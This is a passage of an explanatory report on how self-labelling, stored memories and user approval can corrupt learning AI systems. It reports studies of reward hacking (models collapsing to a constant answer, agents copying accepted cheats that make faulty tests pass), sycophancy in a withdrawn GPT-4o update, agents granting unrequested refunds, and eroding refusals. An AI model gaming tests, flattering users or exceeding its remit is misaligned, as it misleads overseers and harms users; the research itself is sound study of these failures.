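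A majority vote is more accurate than a single answer when right answers agree and wrong ones scatter. If 12 of 32 answers are right and no wrong answer gets more than five votes, the vote is right, even though a single answer picked at random would be right only 37.5% of the time. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested the model Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 problems from the hardest level of a standard mathematics test. Single answers were right 18.5% of the time, but the most common of 64 answers was right for 50.3% of the problems.

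A majority vote is a weak check because it compares the answers only with one another. Running a program against tests or substituting a solution back into an equation can expose an error that every sampled answer shares.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on three sets of problems without the answers: 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 from past AIME competitions, and the 17,398 in DAPO, which come mostly from a site where students train for competitions. They tested the model on other competition problems and compared it with a version trained on the true answers.

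At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on the test problems, whichever set it had trained on. With MATH and AIME, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on true answers, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, its accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the accuracy of the model trained on true answers kept rising slowly.

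As accuracy fell, the model's self-assigned reward rose sharply. By step 1,200, the model was producing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem. An operator who watched only the reward would have thought that training was going well. Training on MATH also led to collapse after more than two passes through the data, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

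#### Why one answer to everything earns the most

The average reward on a question is the share of answers that match the most common one. If 40% of the answers to a hard problem match, the average reward is 0.4, even if the most common answer is correct. A model that answers "1" to every problem always agrees with itself, so it gets the maximum reward of 1.0. A model that always solved every problem would get the same reward, but it would have to learn a lot of mathematics first. Shafayat and colleagues expect training to produce a model that gives the same answer to every problem when that is easier to learn than the task.

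A model gains less by switching to a constant answer when the problems are easy. If 95% of its answers already agree, a constant answer can add only 0.05 to the reward. This helps explain why the researchers could delay the collapse by training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected that third either by how often the original model was right, which requires an answer key, or by the share of its answers that matched the most common one, which doesn't require a key. Neither version collapsed during three passes through the data, and both reached about the same accuracy as training on true answers from the whole set. The self-given reward soon settled at around 0.9, leaving little to gain. The researchers note that a collapse could still happen with longer training.

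Selecting questions where the most common answer has a large share of the votes works like a strict update threshold, since the model learns only where its answers already agree. Such a threshold slows learning in biometrics, but the slowdown was hardly noticeable here, perhaps because what the model learns from easy problems also helps with harder ones.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried collecting all the votes from the original model before training and using the majority answers as labels that never changed. This made training much more stable and gave comparable accuracy. The model can no longer earn a high reward by giving the same answer to every question, because the stored labels differ from question to question and the model can't change them. But nobody has checked these labels, so they are not fixed reference data in the biometric sense.

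### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

In April 2026 Rahman, Shen and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reported a similar collapse on science questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, with majority voting, it improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

In two examples from step 846, the model's written reasoning reached the right result, but its final answer was 0. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, and the reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sucrose. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel turning against friction, and the reasoning reached the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the other sampled answers were 0 too.

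*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which a model trained by majority vote correctly worked out that 109 + 33 = 142 and then answered 0. In these cases the model could still solve the problem. Because the vote ignores the reasoning, the model can learn to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning without losing any reward. A person who read the reasoning would notice the mismatch at once, but reading it would help less with the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained, whose text had become incoherent by then.

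Rahman and colleagues have evidence that wrong labels alone do not cause the collapse. In a separate experiment, they replaced the true answers to a fixed share of the questions with the model's own most common wrong answers. With 30% of the labels wrong, most of their models did nearly as well as with correct labels. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, although Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. These wrong labels stayed the same throughout training, whereas with majority voting the model can change its labels by changing its answers.

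### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

Wilson and colleagues published the strongest case for majority voting in October 2026. They argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading, because training adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to a single set of weights. In their measurements on three models, with batches of at least 64 questions, less than 1% of the change in a model's answers to a question came from that question's own adjustment. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly when the errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

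#### How errors add up

Each question's adjustment is a vector, meaning it has a length and a direction. The sum of vectors with unrelated directions grows only with the square root of their number, while the sum of vectors that have a direction in common eventually grows in proportion to their number. With a hundred times as many questions, unrelated errors add up to about ten times as much, while the common lesson from the right labels adds up to a hundred times as much. In a large enough batch, unrelated errors therefore hardly affect the direction of the update, however many votes are wrong. A larger batch doesn't reduce the share of the total that comes from errors with a common direction.

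Randomly wrong rewards are the simplest case. Suppose each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability ε. Its average value becomes

(1 − 2ε)r + ε

The final ε is the same for every answer, so it disappears when training subtracts the average reward. This leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 30% of the rewards flip, the expected update is 40% as long but points in the same direction.

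#### What the experiments found

For each of five models from two families, the researchers calculated two updates from the same answers, one using majority votes and one using the answer key. They compared the updates' directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for chance differences between batches, the cosine was about 1 for all five models.

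They then deliberately corrupted the answer key, using the smallest of the models. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones reduced it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by this rule reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Both versions had the same number of errors up to that point, so the difference came from whether the errors shared a pattern.

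In the example with 18 wrong answers and 14 right ones, the vote trains the model toward the wrong answer, but the other questions in the batch may outweigh that effect. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update from the batch would still raise the model's accuracy on 82% of them.

Some of the benefit carried over to problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hard test problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only three of the other 68 went from right to wrong, fewer than resampling would produce. Training on majority answers can therefore do more than make a model repeat its most common answer to each question.

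#### How far the result goes

The evidence that majority votes and true answers move the weights in the same direction is strong for these models early in training but much weaker for long training. Wilson and colleagues fully trained only one model, for 26 steps, and true answers still gave better results. After 20 steps of training on true answers, the model's most common answer out of 64 was correct on 84.5% of the full set of test problems, compared with 77.2% after the same number of steps on majority votes and 74.7% before training. Over the nine steps they examined in detail, the errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

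The run may have ended too early to show a collapse. Its 26 steps, at 256 questions each, covered 6,656 questions. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained used 16 questions per step and had trained on between 6,400 and 9,600 when its performance peaked on DAPO. This comparison is rough because the models and settings differ. But the two results are consistent if errors vary at first and become alike later, since a model that increasingly answers 1 is making the same error across all questions. Neither team measured whether errors become more alike as a collapse begins.

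The two teams also seem to disagree about labels from the original model. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20 these labels delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues found that both kinds of label led to comparable final accuracy. Both teams could be right, since weaker updates may slow training without lowering final accuracy.

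### Training repeatedly on the same questions

Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when a model returns to the same questions until its errors accumulate. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training, in which a model practises on the fixed set of test questions it has to answer. They tracked each problem separately across three models and two mathematics tests.

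Overall, the models got worse at 21.6% of the problems and newly learned only 0.7%. On a test of 500 problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8%, while Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them reliably, got worse at only 0.8%.

The Llama model's average accuracy nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If its accuracy had fallen to zero on every problem that got worse, the average could not have ended above 46.2%, so it probably lost only part of its accuracy on many of them. Gains on the other problems outweighed these losses and masked them in the average, much as overall accuracy masked the growing damage in the typing-rhythm tests.

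On the problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes held early in training and almost none of those in the final third. The winning answer changed often from one vote to the next at first, then settled. Once it had settled on a wrong answer, the right one rarely replaced it.

### Two repairs

Lin and colleagues' fix, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often the majority answer to each question changes. While that answer is still changing often, the system reduces the reward for matching it and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. The right answer in the 18-to-14 example would qualify. If a once-contested question settles on one answer, the system skips some later updates on that question. The system has no way to check whether the settled answer is right, so this slows learning from right answers as well as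 wrong ones.

Compared with plain voting, TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. For the Llama model, 28.0% of problems still got worse, down from 60.2%.

Co-rewarding, the method from Zhang and colleagues, changes where the labels come from. In its first version, another model rewords each question, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. This catches errors that depend on wording, but the same model answers both questions, so a misunderstanding that survives rewording goes undetected.

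In the second version, the labels come from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. At each step the teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the current model's:

new teacher = old teacher + (1 − α)(current model − old teacher)

This has the same form as the rule for averaging a biometric template, with 1 − α in place of 1/n. The researchers raised α from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, which corresponds to raising n from 100 to 10,000. The teacher therefore changes more slowly as training goes on, as a template does when its gallery grows. A sudden shift to one constant answer would take many steps to reach the labels.

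The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and the other tests are harder.

| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Vote on reworded questions | 78.4% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
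| Vote by a slow teacher | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

The slow teacher did better than plain voting on all four tests and remained stable throughout. The version with reworded questions was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO. Training on true answers gave clearly better results on the three harder tests, so stability did not make up for the missing answer key. When the researchers stopped updating the teacher, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.0% to 88.4%, and it fell on the other tests too. A slowly updated teacher thus seems to work better than a fixed one, at least for this model.

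### When self-labelling helps and when it fails

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that reward a model for its own confidence or agreement. All of them mainly strengthened preferences the model already had, which helped when its confident answers were right and did harm when they were wrong. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices.

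Preparing a model before self-training can help it benefit from voting. Among the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only those built for mathematics improved lastingly with voting. The researchers then trained a basic Llama model with no mathematical specialisation on worked solutions with correct final answers. After that, voting improved it too, and extra training on mathematical text made the gains larger. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The successful version therefore relied on outside checking before self-training began.

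Voting is also safer on a small, fixed set of questions if the aim is only to do well on that set. In a study by He and colleagues, models trained on small sets avoided collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on a set of 30 competition problems, and suggest that the model settles on an answer to each problem before it learns to give the same answer to all of them. The answers it settles on can still be wrong, as some were on the small sets that Lin and colleagues used.

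The important condition for longer training on large sets is that the model's errors differ from question to question. Common misconceptions violate this condition, as does any habit that earns a reward on every question, such as favouring short answers or always giving the same one. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that such correlated errors become more dangerous as rewards depend less on independent evidence. An agent that stores its work and learns from it later could also carry one mistake into many tasks.

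Vote counts alone can't distinguish a model that has learned the right answers from one that has collapsed, because both answer consistently. Testing the model on a small number of problems with known answers can reveal the difference. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, and accuracy on those problems was enough to identify when to stop training, close to peak accuracy on all their other tests.

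## Agents that learn from stored work and from user approval

An agent can also learn without training by saving a record of each finished task and looking it up when a similar task arrives. If a record contains a mistake, the agent may repeat it and save it again.

### How an agent reuses a finished task

Designs vary, but a common one stores each request together with the work the agent did in response. A new task then goes through four steps:

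1. The system turns the new request into a list of numbers that reflects its content, much as a face matcher does with a picture.
2. It finds the few stored requests whose numbers are most similar.
3. It puts those requests and the earlier work into the model's prompt as examples, and the model carries out the new task.
4. An evaluator decides whether to save the new request and the agent's work.

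Suppose a hospital asks its agent how many patients took a certain drug in March, and the agent's code counts prescriptions instead of patients. A month later, the hospital asks the same question about April, and the agent retrieves that code as the closest example. It changes the month but keeps the mistake, so it now has two wrong records to use for later questions.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency to copy in three agents. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. In all three, the more closely a retrieved request resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following. It makes a memory useful by letting an agent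 repeat work that succeeded, but the agent also copies bad work. The copying tends to get stronger as the memory fills, because closer matches become available.

### Four rules for adding to memory

Xiong and colleagues ran the health-records agent through 2,392 tasks, the driving agent through 2,000 and the attack-detection agent through 1,200. They compared four rules for step 4. The first adds nothing to the starting memory, the second adds everything, and the third adds whatever a language model approves. The fourth adds only work that matches the true answer or, for driving, comes close enough to it. This fourth rule stands in for a careful human reviewer, though a real one would sometimes be wrong. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of stored records in brackets.

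| Rule for adding | Health records | Driving | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Approved by a model | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Checked against the true answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Two of the agents performed worse when they saved everything than when they learned nothing, and the third performed almost the same. All three did best when their work was checked against the true answer. Relying on the model's verdict, the option closest to self-update, nearly doubled the health-records agent's accuracy but made the driving agent perform worse than it did without learning.

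The health-records result is surprising because the "verdict" there was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. That signal let in about 1,780 new records. At 31.4% accuracy, the agent can have answered only about 750 questions correctly, so well over half of the new records must have been wrong. A memory can apparently contain many errors and still help, perhaps because a wrong answer often includes code that is useful for other questions. The driving agent retrieves only one record at a time, whereas the health-records agent retrieves four. This may be part of why the driving agent was harmed more by bad records, since it had no other example to compare them with.

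#### How much of the damage comes from stored errors

To separate the effect of errors in the memory from the other difficulties of driving, Xiong and colleagues repeated each run with the same retrieved records, but replaced the agent's saved paths with the true ones. Under every rule, the agent did better from the start with the true paths. With the two looser rules, the gap widened as the agent did more tasks, as one would expect if errors were leading to further errors. With the strict rule, the gap shrank, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own successful paths than with the true ones.

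In another test, the researchers put random errors in the starting memory and prevented the agent from adding to it. Performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. Copying a bad example is therefore harmful even if the result is never stored.

The model of errors leading to errors that was introduced for biometric templates fits this process well. Here, R, the average number of further wrong records that each wrong record causes, is roughly

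R = retrievals × added chance of a wrong result × chance that the evaluator saves a wrong result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent retrieves a wrong record ten times, each retrieval raises the chance of a wrong result by 20 percentage points, and the evaluator saves half of the wrong results. R is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, the point at which errors stop dying out. Saving everything doubles R, because the last factor becomes 1. Saving only work that agrees with the true answer makes the last factor zero, so a wrong record can still cause errors in the tasks that retrieve it, but those errors are not saved as new records.

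#### Deleting records

Xiong and colleagues also tried two deletion rules. One removes records that the agent has hardly used over the last 200 or 300 tasks. It shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, so most of what the agents had saved was redundant.

Under the other rule, once the agent has retrieved a record about five times, the system checks how well those tasks went and deletes the record if the average is poor. Together with the strict rule for adding records, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% for health records, from 50.9% to 51.8% for driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% for attack detection. Many of the deleted health records came from requests that looked like the current one but needed different work, which can make even a correct record a bad example.

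Deleting stored examples based on their results needs a reliable evaluator just as much as adding examples does, because an evaluator that misjudges the work will throw out good examples as well as let in bad ones. When the model's own verdict guided both addition and deletion, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% for attack detection and from 37.0% to 34.0% for driving, and raised it by less than a point for health records.

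The health-records agent got its best result, 42.9%, with only 248 records when it used both deletion rules and the strict evaluator. The driving agent scored about a point lower than without deletion, and the attack detector scored about the same with only 82 records.

### Getting better at the work and worse at refusing

Checking an agent's work protects its accuracy, but its other behavior can change at the same time. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that improve themselves remain safe. They call it misevolution when self-improvement leads to unintended harm, and they looked for it separately in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

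#### Self-training

The main test of self-training used Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. A program runs the code to check the answers, so the labels are much more reliable than a majority vote. The four models Shao and colleagues examined had become better at mathematics and mostly better at coding. But their share of safe responses to a standard set of 400 harmful requests fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. On 160 requests to write malicious software, the refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6% for one of the two coding models and from 32.5% to 5.0% for the other.

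The researchers found nothing harmful in the problems or solutions that one of these models generated. When they instead trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions directly, its share of safe responses fell even further, to 52.3% compared with 63.5%. They suspect that strong training towards any task can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, even if every example is harmless and correct. This was a small follow-up on one model, but it makes wrong labels an unlikely explanation.

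An agent trained to operate a desktop computer changed in a similar way. It learned from tasks that a second model set for it, which got harder as it improved. After training, the share of 140 risky tasks in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, it had refused before training to edit a frightening picture into an ordinary video to scare viewers, but it carried out the request afterwards.

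#### Accumulated memory

The largest fall in refusals came from adding a memory, without changing the model's weights. A coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Its success rate on those problems rose from 46% to 60%. Shao and colleagues then gave the model the 160 requests for malicious software, first without the memory and then with it. Refusals fell from 159 (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%). The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeeded, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

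The agent had written these memories itself, so the result doesn't depend on examples that researchers chose to mislead it. However, the second prompt was also much longer and told the model that it could learn from earlier successes. Some of the fall may come from that framing rather than from the memories. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, and a different memory system, refusals fell from 46.3% to 11.9%.

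#### Tools and workflows

To test tools, the researchers gave agents pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive, which gave it a reason to write and save a tool. It then had to unpack another archive that could contain a path leading outside the intended folder. Across eight models and 25 pairs, the agent handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. An agent that wrote a new tool for every task could make the same mistakes, so this figure reflects insecure code more than the effects of learning. In a hand-picked example that shows the added danger of reuse more clearly, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where the remaining ages and postal codes could still identify people.

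Agents were also poor at spotting malicious code that the researchers had hidden in public software projects. When asked to turn these projects into tools, each of six models refused at most 7.3% of the time. Telling the models to check for safety beforehand raised the refusal rate to about 69% in the two best cases.

In the workflow test, a program rearranged the steps of a coding system over 20 rounds, keeping whatever solved more programming exercises. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while refusals of requests for malicious software fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and then selected one, tending to prefer the most complete answer. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the selection step chose working code whenever any attempt produced it, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did,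 or about 4.8% of the time (0.363³). The attempts were probably not independent, but this estimate is close to the observed 5.6%.

#### Partial repairs

Shao and colleagues tried a cheap repair for each kind of change. The table compares one example each for weights, memory and workflow.

| What changed | Repair | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
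| Weights | Extra safety training on 1,000 examples | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | A note that memories are for reference only | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | A warning to the selection step about unsafe answers | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of these measures restored safety to its starting level. The note about memories did not harm the coding agent's other work, since the agent still solved 60% of the software problems. The researchers recommend scanning new tools automatically before saving them and checking them again before reuse, but they did not test either step.

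### Approval as a label

Even a user's sincere approval can be a misleading label, because the user may like something the agent should not have done.

#### The agent that gave unrequested refunds

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service desk in which language models played both the agent and its customers. After each exchange, the customer gave a score and a comment, and both went into the agent's memory. Before its next reply, the agent saw how often each available action, such as explaining a policy or giving a refund, had led to a high score.

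Suppose explanations have earned a high score 14 times out of 20, and refunds three times out of three. An agent that picks the response with the higher rate will give a refund even to a customer who only asked about the exchange policy. The customer is happy to get the money and gives a high score, so the record for refunds becomes four out of four. The agent therefore keeps choosing refunds and collects no new scores for explanations.

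The researchers tested the simulated agent on ten questions after every ten exchanges. Its behavior was stable until about the sixtieth exchange and then got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. This shows that a single approved mistake can be enough to cause such a failure, but ten test questions and one simulated history are weak evidence about how suddenly such failures happen in general.

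For most of their measurements, the researchers used hand-written memories instead. They prepared 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three past failures that made a bad action look attractive. Seven models chose the bad action 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. In one of three runs, the number of cases in which a model chose the bad action ranged from 14 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the note that memories are only for reference, the average fell to 51.4%.

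These cases show that capable models will follow a misleading record of past approval. The researchers wrote that record themselves, so we can't tell from these cases how often one would form in real use. The models also resisted more when the stakes were obvious. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to go to the emergency room despite the low ratings for that advice in its memory, while Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

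#### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, a problem with learning from user approval affected ChatGPT users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes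 weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

Adding a useful signal to the reward can do harm, as an example with invented numbers shows (OpenAI has not published its weights). Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and averages 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and averages 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and the ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training begins to favor flattery even though neither signal has become less accurate.

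This loop was much slower than the one behind Cursor's coding assistants, and people at OpenAI decided whether to release each version, but they still missed the problem. The model did well on the company's automated tests, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this check had the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

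In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret an answer they first liked, but it would help less when they stay pleased with bad advice.

#### Whether ordinary feedback is good enough

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (July 2026) argued in *Learning on the Job* that companies already collect enough feedback for agents to keep learning. Their company makes the memory system they tested. An agent attempted each of 97 banking tasks four times for a simulated customer, and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it wrote a short rule for its memory. In one version, it was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, as it might from an expert's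 review.

With no memory, the open model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.3% with the yes-or-no verdict and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and five with the verdict alone.

These are substantial gains on a hard test, but they came from repeating the same tasks. On the first attempt at each task, the learning agents did about as well as the agent with no memory, even though their memory already held lessons from other tasks. The method therefore seems best suited to work where the same situations recur.

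The more serious limitation is that the feedback was never wrong. A program compared the bank's database with the correct final state, and Tablan and colleagues did not study unreliable feedback. When the agent failed and received only a verdict, they let it record what to avoid but not assert a correct action it could not check. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from one yes-or-no answer per task when that answer is true. A thumbs-up carries as much information, but it reports the user's opinion rather than a comparison with the correct result.

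### When the tasks change

Accurate feedback on every task doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps what it has learned. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) gave agents reliable feedback while the kind of work changed every 50 tasks. All the agents ran the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with frozen weights, and they used three methods of learning. ReasoningBank saves lessons and retrieves the one that best matches each new request. GEPA rewrites a set of instructions that the agent reads before every task. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the memory files and the program that controls the agent.

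The table gives averages over four sequences of tasks, in percentage points of accuracy compared with an agent that had learned nothing. The last column shows how much accuracy the agent lost on each kind of task, including kinds it had not yet seen, while it was learning others.

| Method | Gain just after learning a kind of task | Gain at the end of the sequence | Loss while learning other kinds |
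|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

All three methods improved the agents on average, but the agents kept only part of their gains. GEPA learned the most and also lost the most, because every task uses the same instructions. In one sequence, the agent learned to query two databases and then moved on to requests that required software tools. GEPA compressed its seven sections of database advice into one, and the gain on the second database disappeared by the end of the sequence. The database lessons also lowered the agent's accuracy on the new requests by 6.8 points before it had seen any of them, apparently because the instructions now led it to look things up when it should have asked the user.

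#### Similar requests that need opposite actions

The hardest case involved two kinds of request that used the same tools and almost the same wording. In the first, the user had left out a necessary detail, so the agent had to ask for it. In the second, the request was complete, and asking a question counted as a mistake. Under GEPA, training on the first kind made the agent ask for the missing detail more often, in 29.8% of incomplete requests. Subsequent training on the second kind cut that rate to 11.2% and reduced the gain in accuracy from 15.5 points to 2.5.

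Keeping separate memories didn't solve the problem. After both kinds of training, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the wrong kind for 52% of the incomplete requests. The system scored each request as about as similar to its closest match of the other kind as to its closest match of its own kind, so no similarity threshold could separate the two. Biometric systems have the same difficulty telling an ageing owner from a look-alike sibling, except that here the request contains the information needed to tell the two kinds apart. A model that detects the missing detail can act on it, but the similarity score doesn't capture it.

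Xiong and colleagues had found much less trouble when tasks changed. They sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three groups and presented one group after another, and performance stayed close to what it was without the sorting. But they grouped the tasks by similarity, which is also how their agents retrieve records, so an agent would rarely retrieve an example from the wrong group. Together, the two studies suggest that a change of subject is fairly safe for this kind of memory, but that problems arise when the right action changes and the requests look the same.

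### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

A label can also affect other agents that only see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reported 17 experiments in November on agents that could read their teammates' work. The models' weights never changed, so any learning came from context (the text in front of the model), not from training.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions to report impossible tasks and not to write code to fit the tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. An automatic check then applied the label "accepted" to any code that passed the visible tests, including the cheats. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

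When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate test, an accepted cheat appeared in the file as the agent's own earlier attempt, and agents copied it in 72 of 84 cases. Of these setups, this one is the closest to an agent retrieving its own stored work.

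#### Permission and method

These results could arise because agents infer from an accepted cheat that the system tolerates cheating, or because the cheat gives them working code to copy. Vaid separated these explanations by changing only the label. When a line in the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with four of 68 that hadn't read it. Permission clearly matters, but copying was still very high at 68% after the reversal, so the example itself must matter too.

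This makes rejection a weak defense if the rejected work stays visible. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw those cheats, almost all marked as rejected, and 34% of these agents cheated too. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if no label had endorsed the cheat, but 82% did if the system had accepted it.

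Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid arranged 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These rates depend heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. None of the problems could be passed honestly, which makes cheating more appealing than in ordinary work.

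#### How long the effect lasts

Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though it came with no earlier submissions. The rate was 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% in the comparison group. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Repeat cheating thus seems to depend largely on whether the agent can still see the earlier exchange. Vaid did not test what happens if the accepted cheat itself enters a lasting memory or a set of training data.

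## How far an attacker can move a self-updating system in theory

Most of the wrong samples and bad records described so far got in by accident. An attacker can instead choose each sample so that the system accepts it and then shifts as far as possible in the direction the attacker wants. Showing in an experiment that one such attack works doesn't rule out a better one, so Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, looked for the best possible attack on a very simple learning system and proved how far it can move the system. Kloft and Laskov (2012) published the final version under the same title.

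Their system detects intrusions in a computer network. It keeps an average of normal web requests, raises an alarm at any request too far from that average, and learns from the rest. This is mathematically the same as verifying a person against an averaged template. A request that passes corresponds to an accepted sample, and a false alarm to a false rejection. The problem came from the design of virus and intrusion detectors. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis to work by Nelson and Joseph in 2005 and 2006, and *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sets out that early version.

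### The best attack sample

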